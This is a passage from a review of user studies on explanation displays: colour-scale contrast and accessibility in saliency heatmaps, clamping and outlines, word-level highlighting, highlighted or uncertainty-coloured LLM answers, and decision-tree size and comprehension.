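where $L_1$ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one. Black has a luminance of 0 and white has 1, so the ratio runs from 1 for identical luminances to 21 for black and white. (This is not the contrast formula that Legge and colleagues used.)

To find a colour's luminance, software first converts its red, green and blue values into amounts of light, $R$, $G$ and $B$, and then adds them with weights that reflect how bright each looks to the eye:

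$$L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.$$

Pure red therefore has a luminance of 0.2126 and pure blue 0.0722. Pure yellow combines full red with full green, which gives 0.9278. For the two examples of legibility that Labarta and colleagues give in their CUE model, the contrasts are:

- yellow on white: $(1 + 0.05)/(0.9278 + 0.05) \approx 1.07$
- red against blue: $(0.2126 + 0.05)/(0.0722 + 0.05) \approx 2.15$

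The guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 3:1 for graphics needed to understand a page. Both colour pairs fail, including the red and blue that Labarta and colleagues use as their good example. Their choice is still reasonable, because most people can tell red from blue at once. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it uses only luminance.

Hue difference and lightness contrast are separate properties. Light blue and dark blue share a hue but differ in lightness, while a red and a green of equal luminance differ only in hue. People see fine detail mainly through luminance. If a heatmap uses red and blue of similar luminance, large regions should therefore be easy to tell apart, but thin red lines or scattered red specks on blue, such as those in a raw gradient map, should be harder to make out.

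A continuous colour scale cannot meet the 3:1 contrast minimum at every step. If each colour had to differ from the next by 3:1, the range from black to white would hold only three colours, including black, because a fourth would need a contrast of 27:1 with black, more than white has. The Consortium's explanatory notes exempt colour gradients that represent a measurement, and name heat maps as an example. The contrast formula is still useful for checking labels and outlines, and for checking how easily readers who can't rely on hue can distinguish a scale's colours.

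Blending a heatmap with a photograph changes the contrast again. A half-opaque red patch turns pink over a white part of the photograph and dark red over a black part. These two colours have a contrast of 4.5, even though they represent the same attribution score. Over white, half-opaque red and half-opaque blue have a contrast of only 1.3, but they may represent opposite scores. In such a heatmap, the photograph affects lightness far more than the scores do, so the reader has to rely on hue.

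### What common explanation tools use

Several popular libraries for drawing explanation heatmaps have a default colour scale. The last column shows the result of applying the contrast formula to the two ends of each scale.

| Library | Default colours, from lowest to highest score | Contrast between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | jet: dark blue, cyan, yellow, dark red | 1.5 |
| Captum, with the sign dropped | near-white to dark blue | 12.3 |
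| Captum, with the sign shown | red, white, green | 1.3 |
| Zennit | BWR: blue, white, red | 2.15 |
| SHAP (image plots) | blue, transparent, red | 1.1 |

A popular Grad-CAM tool still uses the rainbow colour map jet. Jet's dark blue and dark red ends have almost the same luminance, so the least and most important parts of a heatmap look much alike when printed in black and white. The brightest colour is yellow, which sits about two-thirds of the way up the scale and has a contrast ratio of about 10:1 with the dark red at the top. According to Scientific American, yellow in a rainbow colour map often looks like a peak although it represents a middling value. On a Grad-CAM heatmap, this would draw attention to a ring around the most important spot.

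Captum's colour scale for unsigned scores best fits the experimental findings, because its lightness changes steadily and darker colours represent higher scores. It fits less well when the colours are half-transparent over a photograph.

For scales that show the sign, low contrast between the ends can be reasonable. A score of −0.8 matters as much as a score of 0.8, and equally dark colours make them look equally important. But readers then have to rely on hue alone to see whether a part of the image counted for or against the prediction, and some readers can't distinguish every pair of hues.

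### Colour vision deficiency and Cividis

According to Nuñez and colleagues, colour vision deficiency affects up to 8% of men and 0.5% of women, and mostly involves red and green. Captum's red and green can look much the same to someone with a severe red-green deficiency, because the two colours differ little in lightness. Red and blue are a safer pair, since people with red-green deficiency see red as dark yellow and can still tell blue from yellowish colours.

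Nuñez and colleagues designed Cividis to look nearly the same to people with and without red-green colour deficiency. They started from viridis and used a published simulation to work out how its colours look to someone with complete red-green colour blindness. They then moved these colours into a colour space where equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences, spaced them evenly along their path from blue to yellow, and made lightness increase linearly over the widest range that a normal screen can show. The contrast ratio between the two ends is about 12.5 by the web formula.

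The study evaluated the Cividis colour scale by calculation. For neighbouring points along a line through a microscope image, it compared the difference in the data with the computed difference in perceived colour to see how closely they matched. Nobody read data from the scale as part of the study. The only user reaction it reports is that some colleagues found Cividis less attractive than viridis because it has fewer colours. The study therefore shows that Cividis meets its design goals according to a model of colour vision, but not that people with colour vision deficiency read it faster or more accurately.

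### The experiment by Labarta and colleagues

Labarta and colleagues used Cividis in explanation heatmaps in an online experiment. In March 2025 they recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 who said they were colour-blind. The other 23 reported low vision or another impairment.

Each participant saw 16 photographs with heatmaps that explained how a classifier had labelled them. Each participant saw heatmaps from only one of three attribution methods (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME), but in all three colour scales (BWR, Coolwarm and Cividis). For each photograph, participants judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could do the task.

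Average accuracy was 51.4% and did not differ significantly between people with and without impairments. However, people with impairments were less confident, reported more effort and felt less efficient with all three scales. The next table gives the size of each gap as a rank-biserial correlation, $r$. If one person is picked at random from each group, $r$ is the chance that the person without an impairment gives the more favourable rating, minus the chance that the person with an impairment does. Ignoring ties, an $r$ of 0.30 means odds of about 65 to 35, and 0.69 means about 85 to 15.

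| Rating | BWR | Cividis | Coolwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Effort | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Efficiency | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues draw two main conclusions that their results do not fully support. The first is that colour scales affect how people experience a heatmap but not how well they perform. The second is that the Cividis scale widened the gap for people with impairments rather than closing it.

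#### Accuracy near chance

Accuracy this close to chance leaves little room for a poor display to lower it. The other performance figures also suggest that people could hardly do the task. Assuming that "recall" refers to predictions that were right, people accepted 70% of the classifier's right predictions and 67% of its wrong ones, so they mostly said "correct" regardless of what they saw. There is also little sign that some participants were skilled readers. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, less than the 12.5 or so that pure guessing on 16 yes-or-no questions would produce.

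The heatmaps may not have contained the answer. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, and a classifier can use the right part of a fish and still get the species wrong. To find out whether colour affects accuracy, an experiment needs questions that participants can answer from the scores, such as which of two marked regions contributed more. Colour could easily make a difference on questions like these.

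#### Comparisons between groups, not scales

The published table compares people with and without impairments within each colour scale. It doesn't compare one scale with another, and there are no average ratings for each scale. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that Cividis was worse than BWR for people with impairments. Suppose their confidence rose from 65% with BWR to 68% with Cividis, while everyone else's rose from 74% to 82%. The gap would grow even though both groups became more confident. It could also grow by the same amount if people with impairments became less confident, and the table doesn't show which happened.

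#### The number of people behind each row

The table gives group sizes of 377 and 78 for every scale, but the figures for Cividis and Coolwarm don't fit those sizes. Labarta and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups. Ignoring ties, its test statistic follows from the effect size and the group sizes:

$$z = r\sqrt{\frac{3n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2+1}}.$$

With groups of 377 and 78, the confidence gap for Cividis ($r = 0.46$) should give a $z$ of about 6.4 and a p-value far below one in a million. But the reported p-value is 0.0016, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.2. Ties can't explain the mismatch, because correcting for them would make $z$ larger.

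The BWR figures do fit, since the efficiency gap of 0.25 gives a $z$ of 3.5 and the reported p-value of 0.0004. For Cividis and Coolwarm, all the ratings suggest samples of about 110 people. If 17% of them had impairments, as in the full sample, each comparison included only about 19 such people. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Labarta and colleagues don't mention smaller samples.

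With so few people, the differences between scales are much less certain. In a rough calculation that treats the samples as independent, the confidence gap for Cividis is only about one standard error above the gap for BWR, which could easily be chance. Its efficiency gap is about 1.7 standard errors above BWR's. Only Coolwarm's efficiency gap stands out, at about 2.7 standard errors above BWR's, and that is one of six such comparisons.

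#### Who took part

The 55 people who reported colour blindness make up 12% of the sample. At the rates Nuñez and colleagues give, even an all-male sample of 455 would contain only about 36 people with it. Perhaps the study attracted people with colour blindness, or some participants misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. Labarta and colleagues relied on self-reports, whereas Schloss and colleagues screened their participants with a colour-vision test.

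Labarta and colleagues ran their study online, which wasn't a flaw in itself. In *A Crowdsourced Approach to Colormap Assessment*, Turton, Ware and colleagues (2017) tested a colour-scale task on ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, a group of women only (who rarely have colour vision deficiency) and people recruited because they had it. They concluded that the platform can be acceptable for this kind of research. But researchers studying accessibility need to know who has which impairment. Labarta and colleagues also put colour blindness and low vision in the same group, although Cividis was never meant to help with low vision.

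#### Differences between the scales besides accessibility

BWR and Coolwarm are diverging scales with a pale middle, while Cividis runs from dark to light. Nuñez and colleagues intended Cividis for data that run from low to high, and accept that diverging scales suit some other data better. LRP produces both positive and negative scores. If the software centred Cividis on zero, irrelevant pixels would be mid-grey, negative ones dark blue and positive ones yellow, with no white background to make the important pixels stand out. Any disadvantage of Cividis could come from this mismatch between scale and data instead of from its accessible colours.

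Lightness contrast doesn't explain the pattern either. Coolwarm, whose ends have equal luminance (a contrast of 1.0), had the widest gaps, but Cividis, which has by far the strongest contrast between its ends, still had wider gaps than BWR. A fairer test of accessible colours would compare two diverging scales that differ only in hue, such as red-white-green and red-white-blue with matching lightness, among people whose colour vision the researchers have checked.

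## Experiments on how saliency is drawn over images and text

Besides choosing a colour scale, heatmap designers decide whether to colour every pixel or only the highest-scoring ones, where to set the clamping limits, and whether to cover the photograph or outline parts of it. With text, they can colour the words or draw a bar for each one. These choices can change people's judgements even when the scores stay the same.

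### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of drawing a saliency map over a photograph:

- A binary mask shows the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold and hides the rest.
- A contour display draws five curves, each joining pixels with the same score, like the height lines on a hiking map.
- A heatmap colours every pixel according to its score.

The contours and heatmaps used the same colour scale, which ran from dark through red to yellow. All the scores came from applying Grad-CAM to one image classifier. For each photograph, Zhao and colleagues computed maps for the classifier's five highest-ranked labels, so many maps explained a wrong label and didn't match the object well.

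Ninety people took part, 49 from the recruitment website Prolific and 41 college students. Thirty saw only masks, thirty only contours and thirty only heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with one object outlined, next to a grid of nine renderings of the same map. The nine differed only in their thresholds or clamping limits. The participant selected every rendering that captured the object, which could be none or all nine. A good rendering had to cover most of the object, cover little else, and include the object's most characteristic parts. Zhao and colleagues chose the grid because, in early tests that showed one rendering at a time, answers varied a lot and depended heavily on the order.

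To measure how well a map really matched an object, they used intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the object and the highlighted region}}{\text{area inside either of them}}$$

For this calculation, the highlighted region contained all pixels scoring above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest scores. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels. A map that spills over the object, highlighting 500 pixels including 90 of the object's, has an IoU of 90/510, or 0.18. A map that falls short of the object, highlighting 20 pixels including 18 of the object's, has an IoU of 18/102, also 0.18. Each participant saw 20 maps that spilled over, 20 that fell short and 20 that partly overlapped the object.

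People accepted more renderings as the true overlap (IoU) rose, and the increase was steeper with contours and heatmaps than with masks. For each 0.1 rise in IoU, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour displays, 0.8 more of the heatmaps and 0.44 more of the masks (slopes of 8.53, 7.96 and 4.36). The difference between contours and heatmaps was not statistically significant. When the overlap was poor, the type of display mattered little.

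Masks probably did worse because they can't show that one highlighted area matters less than another. A mask with a threshold of 0.1 fills nearly everything evenly, while contours that start at 0.1 still show where the peak is. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps and another accepted only three of the masks. The first seems to have ignored the dim colours around the bear and overlooked a dark gap at its waist, which cut the bear in two in the masks.

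People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine renderings when the map extended beyond the object, and 2.41 when it didn't fully cover it. For maps that extended beyond the object, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people accept a poor fit as long as the map covers the object.

The grid may explain part of this difference. A high threshold can trim a map that spills over until it fits, and a low one can enlarge a map that falls short. Participants tended to choose thresholds accordingly. The number of renderings they accepted therefore also depends on how many of the nine settings produced a good fit. Someone who sees a single heatmap, as most users do, might be less forgiving.

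Participants rated contours as taking more mental effort than heatmaps, with averages of 5.6 and 4.97 on the NASA Task Load Index. The difference could be chance, because each average has a margin of error of about 0.47 and the ranges overlap. Since contours also had no clear advantage in the main task, the study gives designers little reason to prefer them to heatmaps.

When a map spilled over, people accepted fewer renderings if it had many different score levels scattered across it, and more if it was a simple block of high scores. People also accepted more renderings for objects with complicated outlines, although Zhao and colleagues had expected these objects to be harder to judge.

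### How clamping changes a map

The nine heatmaps in a grid differed only in their clamping limits. For a score $t$ between 0 and 1, a lower limit $p_0$ and an upper limit $p_1$, the position on the colour scale is

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{t - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < t \le p_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } t > p_1 \end{cases}$$

where 0 is the darkest colour and 1 the brightest. The next table applies this to three pixels.

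| Limits | Score 0.3 | Score 0.45 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

With colour-scale limits of 0 and 1, the three pixels have fairly similar colours and the map looks diffuse. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the first pixel goes dark, the second drops to a quarter of the scale and the third stays in the middle. The same map now looks sharp, as if the classifier had relied on a small, well-defined area.

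Zhao and colleagues found that the lower limit had the strongest effect on whether people thought a heatmap fitted the object. The last two rows of the table suggest why. Raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.4 hides the first pixel, which shrinks the visible region, while lowering the upper limit from 1 to 0.6 brightens all three pixels without hiding any. People were judging whether the region covered the object and stayed inside it, so the limit that moves the region's edge should matter most.

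However, people gave similar judgements when two pairs of limits had the same midpoint, even if one pair was much further apart. For example, limits of 0 and 1 and limits of 0.4 and 0.6 both have a midpoint of 0.5. The narrower pair gives a sharper picture, but sharpness alone did not make the map seem to fit better. This result is hard to reconcile with a special role for the lower limit, which is 0 in one pair and 0.4 in the other. Perhaps people treat the dim fringe of a diffuse heatmap as background and see the edge near the middle of the colour scale. The analysis is too coarse to test this because it sorted all possible pairs of limits into only nine groups.

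### Fit and understanding

The study measures whether a map seems to fit an object, not whether people understand the classifier. Participants never had to predict the classifier's label or decide whether it was right. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a map covers a beagle well enough for a viewer to expect the label "beagle", but the classifier's label is "grass".

The way a map is drawn can also increase people's agreement with it without good reason. Maps that extended beyond an object received more approval as contours than as masks, although the scores were the same. If the classifier had used the background, the people who rejected those maps had noticed something true about how it worked.

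Zhao and colleagues built a prototype tool that predicts, for each threshold, whether people will agree that a map fits. They stress that it does not identify the best threshold. A designer who always picked the threshold with the highest predicted agreement would make maps more convincing even for a classifier that relies on the wrong parts of the input.

The results also come from people with little or unknown AI background and from a method that produces smooth, coarse maps. Results might differ for maps made of scattered specks, such as raw gradient maps.

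### Clipping, overlays and outlines

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much of an explanation stays hidden when a few extreme scores leave the rest of a map dark. For a photograph that a network labels "fireboat", a map drawn without clamping those scores shows roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which account for only 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, it took around 150,000 of a million pixels to account for 80% of the attribution.

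Screens commonly use brightness levels from 0 to 255, and the highest-scoring pixel gets 255. In the fireboat map, covering 75% of the total attribution requires including pixels with scores 25 times lower than the highest. Those pixels get a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping lowers every score above the 99th percentile to that percentile's value. This reduces the ratio from 25 to 5, so the same pixels get a brightness of about 50 and become visible.

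Researchers often clamp the lowest and highest saliency scores when they prepare figures. For example, *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets all scores below the 80th percentile to the lower limit and all scores above the 99th to the upper limit. Four-fifths of the pixels then get the bottom colour, so the visible region covers a fifth of the image whether the network relied on a tiny detail or the whole scene. That region will tend to extend beyond a small object and will cover only part of a very large one. Readers who don't know the limits could mistake the region's size for a property of the network.

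The next choice is how to combine the map with the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues laid coloured scores over a greyscale copy so that the photograph's colours didn't interfere with the map's. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the scores as a soft window that reveals the important parts of the photograph. This keeps the original colours, but if the software multiplies each pixel by its score, important pixels that are dark in the photograph stay dark.

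Outlines leave more of the photograph visible. To draw them, Sundararajan and colleagues fill small holes in the map, remove stray specks and group the remaining pixels into connected regions. They then add up the scores in each region, keep the regions with the highest totals and draw only their borders. An outline shows where an important region is but not how the scores vary inside it. Removing specks, like smoothing, can discard accurate information.

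They tested these choices with five ophthalmologists, using photographs of the retina that a network had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can damage sight. Two of the doctors assessed each photograph. They first made their own diagnosis, then chose which of two displays of the same scores better supported it.

For 87 photographs, the doctors compared an unclipped map with one clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles. They preferred the unclipped map about two to one. The unclipped map missed important features more often but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. For another 51 photographs, they preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they did not prefer the outlines, they said the outlines had missed something important. Sundararajan and colleagues didn't compare outlines with unclipped maps, so the experiment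 can't show which of those the doctors would prefer.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the clipping limits in this test were probably too aggressive, so the result isn't evidence against milder clipping. They suggest giving users a slider to adjust the limits. This would let a doctor check for missed features without always looking at a cluttered map. It would also let the doctor stop at whichever setting agrees with the diagnosis.

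The experiment measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy, and the display doctors prefer may hide a model's faults. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that many photographs of diseased eyes came from one make of camera, and that the network had learned to use that camera's notch. A doctor could fairly call the notch irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the network's use of it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the network.

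### Coloured words

A heatmap over text seems easier to read than one over a photograph, because each word has a single colour and no picture lies underneath. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people interpret the colours as intended.

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 150 sentences from English online reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. Participants believed that the shading explained how an AI had judged whether a review was positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so long words were no more likely to be strongly shaded than short ones, and any effect of word length on the ratings had to come from the participants.

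Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did understand the basic idea. But longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. Schuff and colleagues think longer words look more important because they have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings drifted upwards during the experiment.

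Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. This confusion undermines a main purpose of such explanations, since users would want to find out if a model relies on punctuation.

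Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and scores computed from a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used sentences from Wikipedia, with random scores for 64 people and computed scores for another 36. The next table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect in four of these experiments.

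| Property | English reviews, random scores | German fact-checking, random scores | English reviews, computed scores | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strength of colour relative to the rest of the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
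| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no |

Only word length had an effect in all four, and Jacovi and colleagues also found this effect in their experiment with computed scores. The other results may depend on the language, the task or chance. German capitalises all nouns, for example, which may have made capital letters more noticeable.

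#### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word affects how people read the next. In "New York", a reader might think "York" is important because "New" is dark red. They call this effect assimilation. In the opposite effect, contrast, a word looks less important because its neighbour is darker. They identified phrases by combining grammatical analysis with a measure of how often two words occur together.

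With random scores, a word to the left had a pulling effect if it was in the same phrase, while neighbours outside the phrase had a contrast effect. With computed scores, both effects came from the word to the right in the same phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that computed scores for neighbouring words are related, which could explain the difference.

The evidence that neighbouring words matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern. With random scores, the clearest result was contrast from an unrelated word on the left (p = 0.002). Two other results only just reached significance (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049), and the directions changed in the second experiment. Giving a whole phrase such as "New York" one colour would avoid different shades within it, but these experiments did not test this.

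#### Colour correction and bar charts

In their experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce these distortions. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

They used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then corrected the colours by making the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker, in small steps, until the predicted distortion was close to zero. The correction flattened the drift in ratings over time, but that drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colours in this experiment, so there may have been little to correct. The corrected colours also produced a new word-length bias as bad as the old one and raised ratings overall.

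Bar charts eliminated the word-length bias. Every bar has the same width, so longer words don't get more ink. Bars also have a fixed top and bottom, whereas readers have to compare each colour with the others in the sentence. A word's rank within its sentence still affected the ratings, although Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to remove this effect too.

This result partly supports Cleveland and McGill's advice to show amounts by length or position instead of colour. With bars, one irrelevant property stopped affecting the ratings. But the experiment can't show that people read bars more accurately, because ratings from 1 to 7 have no correct answer. Bars take up space and separate the scores from the words, which may slow people down in a long text. They are probably better for a short sentence where the relative sizes of the scores matter.

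### Highlighted text in language-model answers

Coloured text is now also used to help people check answers from chatbots and other language models. The colours may mark the facts that an answer uses or the words where the model's uncertainty was high. These are not attribution scores, but the displays look similar. The experiments test whether people notice when the AI is wrong, which the word-rating studies did not measure.

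In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to repeat a question with its key facts highlighted and then highlight the same facts in the answer. They gave 63 students ten answers each to check, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions involved arithmetic or reading comprehension, and half the answers in the full set were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them.

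| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

The highlights cut checking time by 24%, but people accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers with highlights. The highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

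Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because language models are usually right. If a model is right with probability $M$, a person's expected accuracy is

$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i,$$

where $H_c$ and $H_i$ are the person's accuracy on right and wrong answers. With the figures in the table, highlights raise $P$ only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.33 percentage points across their datasets.

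$P$ can rise even when people miss more errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. People would judge about 83% of the answers correctly with highlights and 78% without, but they would accept about 23 of the 50 wrong answers with highlights and 14 without. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than double-checking a right one, as in medicine, the highlights do harm even though people judge more answers correctly overall.

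The evidence for the harm is also stronger than for the benefit. Scores varied widely between people, and the paper gives no significance tests. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain on right answers is only 0.9, so the gain could easily be chance.

One scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. Nguyen and colleagues treated running out of time as judging the answer wrong. People without highlights took longer, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

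The mistakes that people missed show how highlights can mislead. One question was how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two and answered "two", but the passage mentioned a third. In another case, the highlighted facts were correct, but the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights make it easy to check that the facts in an answer came from the question, but they don't help people notice a missing fact or a mistake in the reasoning, and may draw attention away from both.

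#### Marking uncertain words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that colours warning about doubtful words made people less careful. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw the words on a red background that got darker as the model's probability for the word fell. They could point at a word to see its exact uncertainty, or hide the colour on words below a chosen level of uncertainty.

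This group agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose by similar amounts when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Overall accuracy and the time people took didn't change significantly. In their comments, participants disagreed about the colours, and some said the colours helped them decide what to check.

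A likely explanation is that people took the uncoloured words as safe. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that when an answer is partly highlighted, readers may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the rest. The risk is greatest when a model consistently repeats the same false claim, because methods that measure inconsistency between answers will then find little uncertainty. Word probabilities have a similar weakness, since a model can assign high probabilities to the words of a false statement.

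Villavicencio and colleagues also tested a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer and a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning. Neither increased agreement, and both made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also consulted the linked sources and searched the web less. The three displays used different calculations of uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of display.

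Other experiments have had different results. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes one where highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject correct answers more often. In another, colouring text by how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust. Highlighting can therefore make people more likely to accept or reject answers whether they are right or wrong. An experiment has to include both right and wrong answers to distinguish this effect from better judgement.

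#### Pointing to the evidence

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a PDF document. Passages retrieved from the document and explanations written by a language model both saved time compared with the PDF alone, but only the explanations made people worse at spotting wrong answers. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the full document may be better for complex ones.

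*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that selects evidence for checking the answers of web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. People checked answers more efficiently with the tool. When the agent was right, their accuracy was 96.4% with the tool and 89.3% without it. When the agent was wrong, it was 67.9% with the tool and 60.7% without it. Accuracy was higher in both cases, so there is no sign that the evidence made people too trusting, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 28 answers in each group, so each improvement would be only two more correct judgements.

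## Experiments on the size of trees and rule sets

Most experiments with tracing tasks, in which people follow a tree or rule set to a known answer, have tested how size affects reading. Size can mean the number of leaves, the depth of the tree or the number of branches at each test. A large tree may still be quick to use if the reader needs only a small part of it.

### A survey with eleven trees

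In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and fish. They chose animals because everyone knows something about them. Of the 69 respondents, 52 finished the survey and 17 did only the first task. All 69 were researchers, staff or students in computing departments in Slovenia and Croatia, so they probably found trees easier than the general public would.

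The survey used 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves, depths of 2 to 7 and branching factors (the number of branches that leave each test) of 2 to 4. To make trees with three-way tests, Piltaver and colleagues merged pairs of features. For example, they combined "aquatic" and "breathes" into one feature that separated land animals, water animals that breathe and water animals that don't. They kept the trees small enough for the labels to be readable on screen.

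Four tasks had right answers:

| Task | What respondents did | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class from a table of its features | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Worked out which features would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
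| Discover | Found an unusual feature within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

In the other 19 questions, respondents rated single trees or compared two trees side by side.

The order of questions within each task varied between respondents, so practice didn't favour any particular tree. Respondents also had to get a trial question right before starting each task. Instead of paying respondents, Piltaver and colleagues made the survey a competition by showing them how their scores compared with other people's.

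Experience with trees mattered more in the harder tasks. Data-mining experts got 99% of the classify questions right, and students made about three times as many errors. Experts scored 96% and students 83% in the explain task, and the scores were 89% and 64% in the discover task. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. A study that tested only experts, or used only easy questions, could therefore miss difficulties that other readers would have.

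### What slows people down

Question depth, or how far down the tree the reader must go to answer a question, had the strongest effect. Piltaver and colleagues compared each respondent's performance on questions one step apart in depth, keeping the number of leaves and the branching factor the same or nearly the same. In the classify task, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18.

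Those counts show that the effect was consistent, but not how many seconds each extra level added. Accuracy in the classify task didn't change with depth. The questions were so easy that the few wrong answers were probably slips. In the other three tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the decline was not statistically significant.

Response times are clearer evidence of reading difficulty in the classify task than in the explain task. Respondents answered each classify question with one click, but explain questions took as many clicks as their depth, so deeper ones would have taken longer even if they were no harder to read.

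Extra leaves also made people slower, but only on nontrivial questions, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for question depth. This makes sense for the classify task, because someone classifying a frog follows one path down the tree and can ignore the leaves on other branches. In the validate and discover tasks, people had to look at more of the tree, and the effect of leaf count was closer to that of question depth.

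The branching factor likewise had no effect on trivial questions and some effect on harder ones. One reason it doesn't matter more may be that adding branches to each test reduces the number of tests. A tree with nine leaves needs eight two-way tests but only four three-way tests, so the reader of the three-way tree has fewer tests to get through but more branches to choose between at each one.

The wording of a question had a larger effect than any of these properties. When a statement in the validate task contained a negative, people took longer, made more mistakes and rated the question as harder. Piltaver and colleagues advise designers to avoid negatives in trees and rules too, which is a reasonable extension, although this comparison tested negatives in the statements people checked.

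### How people rate whole trees

Near the end of the survey, respondents rated how easy each of the 11 trees was to understand. The average rating correlated most strongly with the number of leaves (0.97), followed by the total number of nodes, counting both tests and leaves (0.88), tree depth (0.57) and the branching factor (0.17).

This seems to conflict with the timed tasks, where question depth mattered more than leaf count. However, someone rating a whole tree has no particular question to answer and so has to understand every leaf, whereas someone with a question can ignore most of them. Leaf count is therefore a good guide to how complicated a tree looks, but question depth is a better guide to how long it takes to answer a particular question.

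With only 11 trees, some of the correlations are very uncertain. A standard calculation that treats the trees as a random sample gives 95% intervals of about 0.89 to 0.99 for leaf count and about zero to 0.87 for tree depth. So the survey is good evidence that people find trees with more leaves harder to understand, but we can't tell from it how much tree depth matters.

#### Preferences about drawing style

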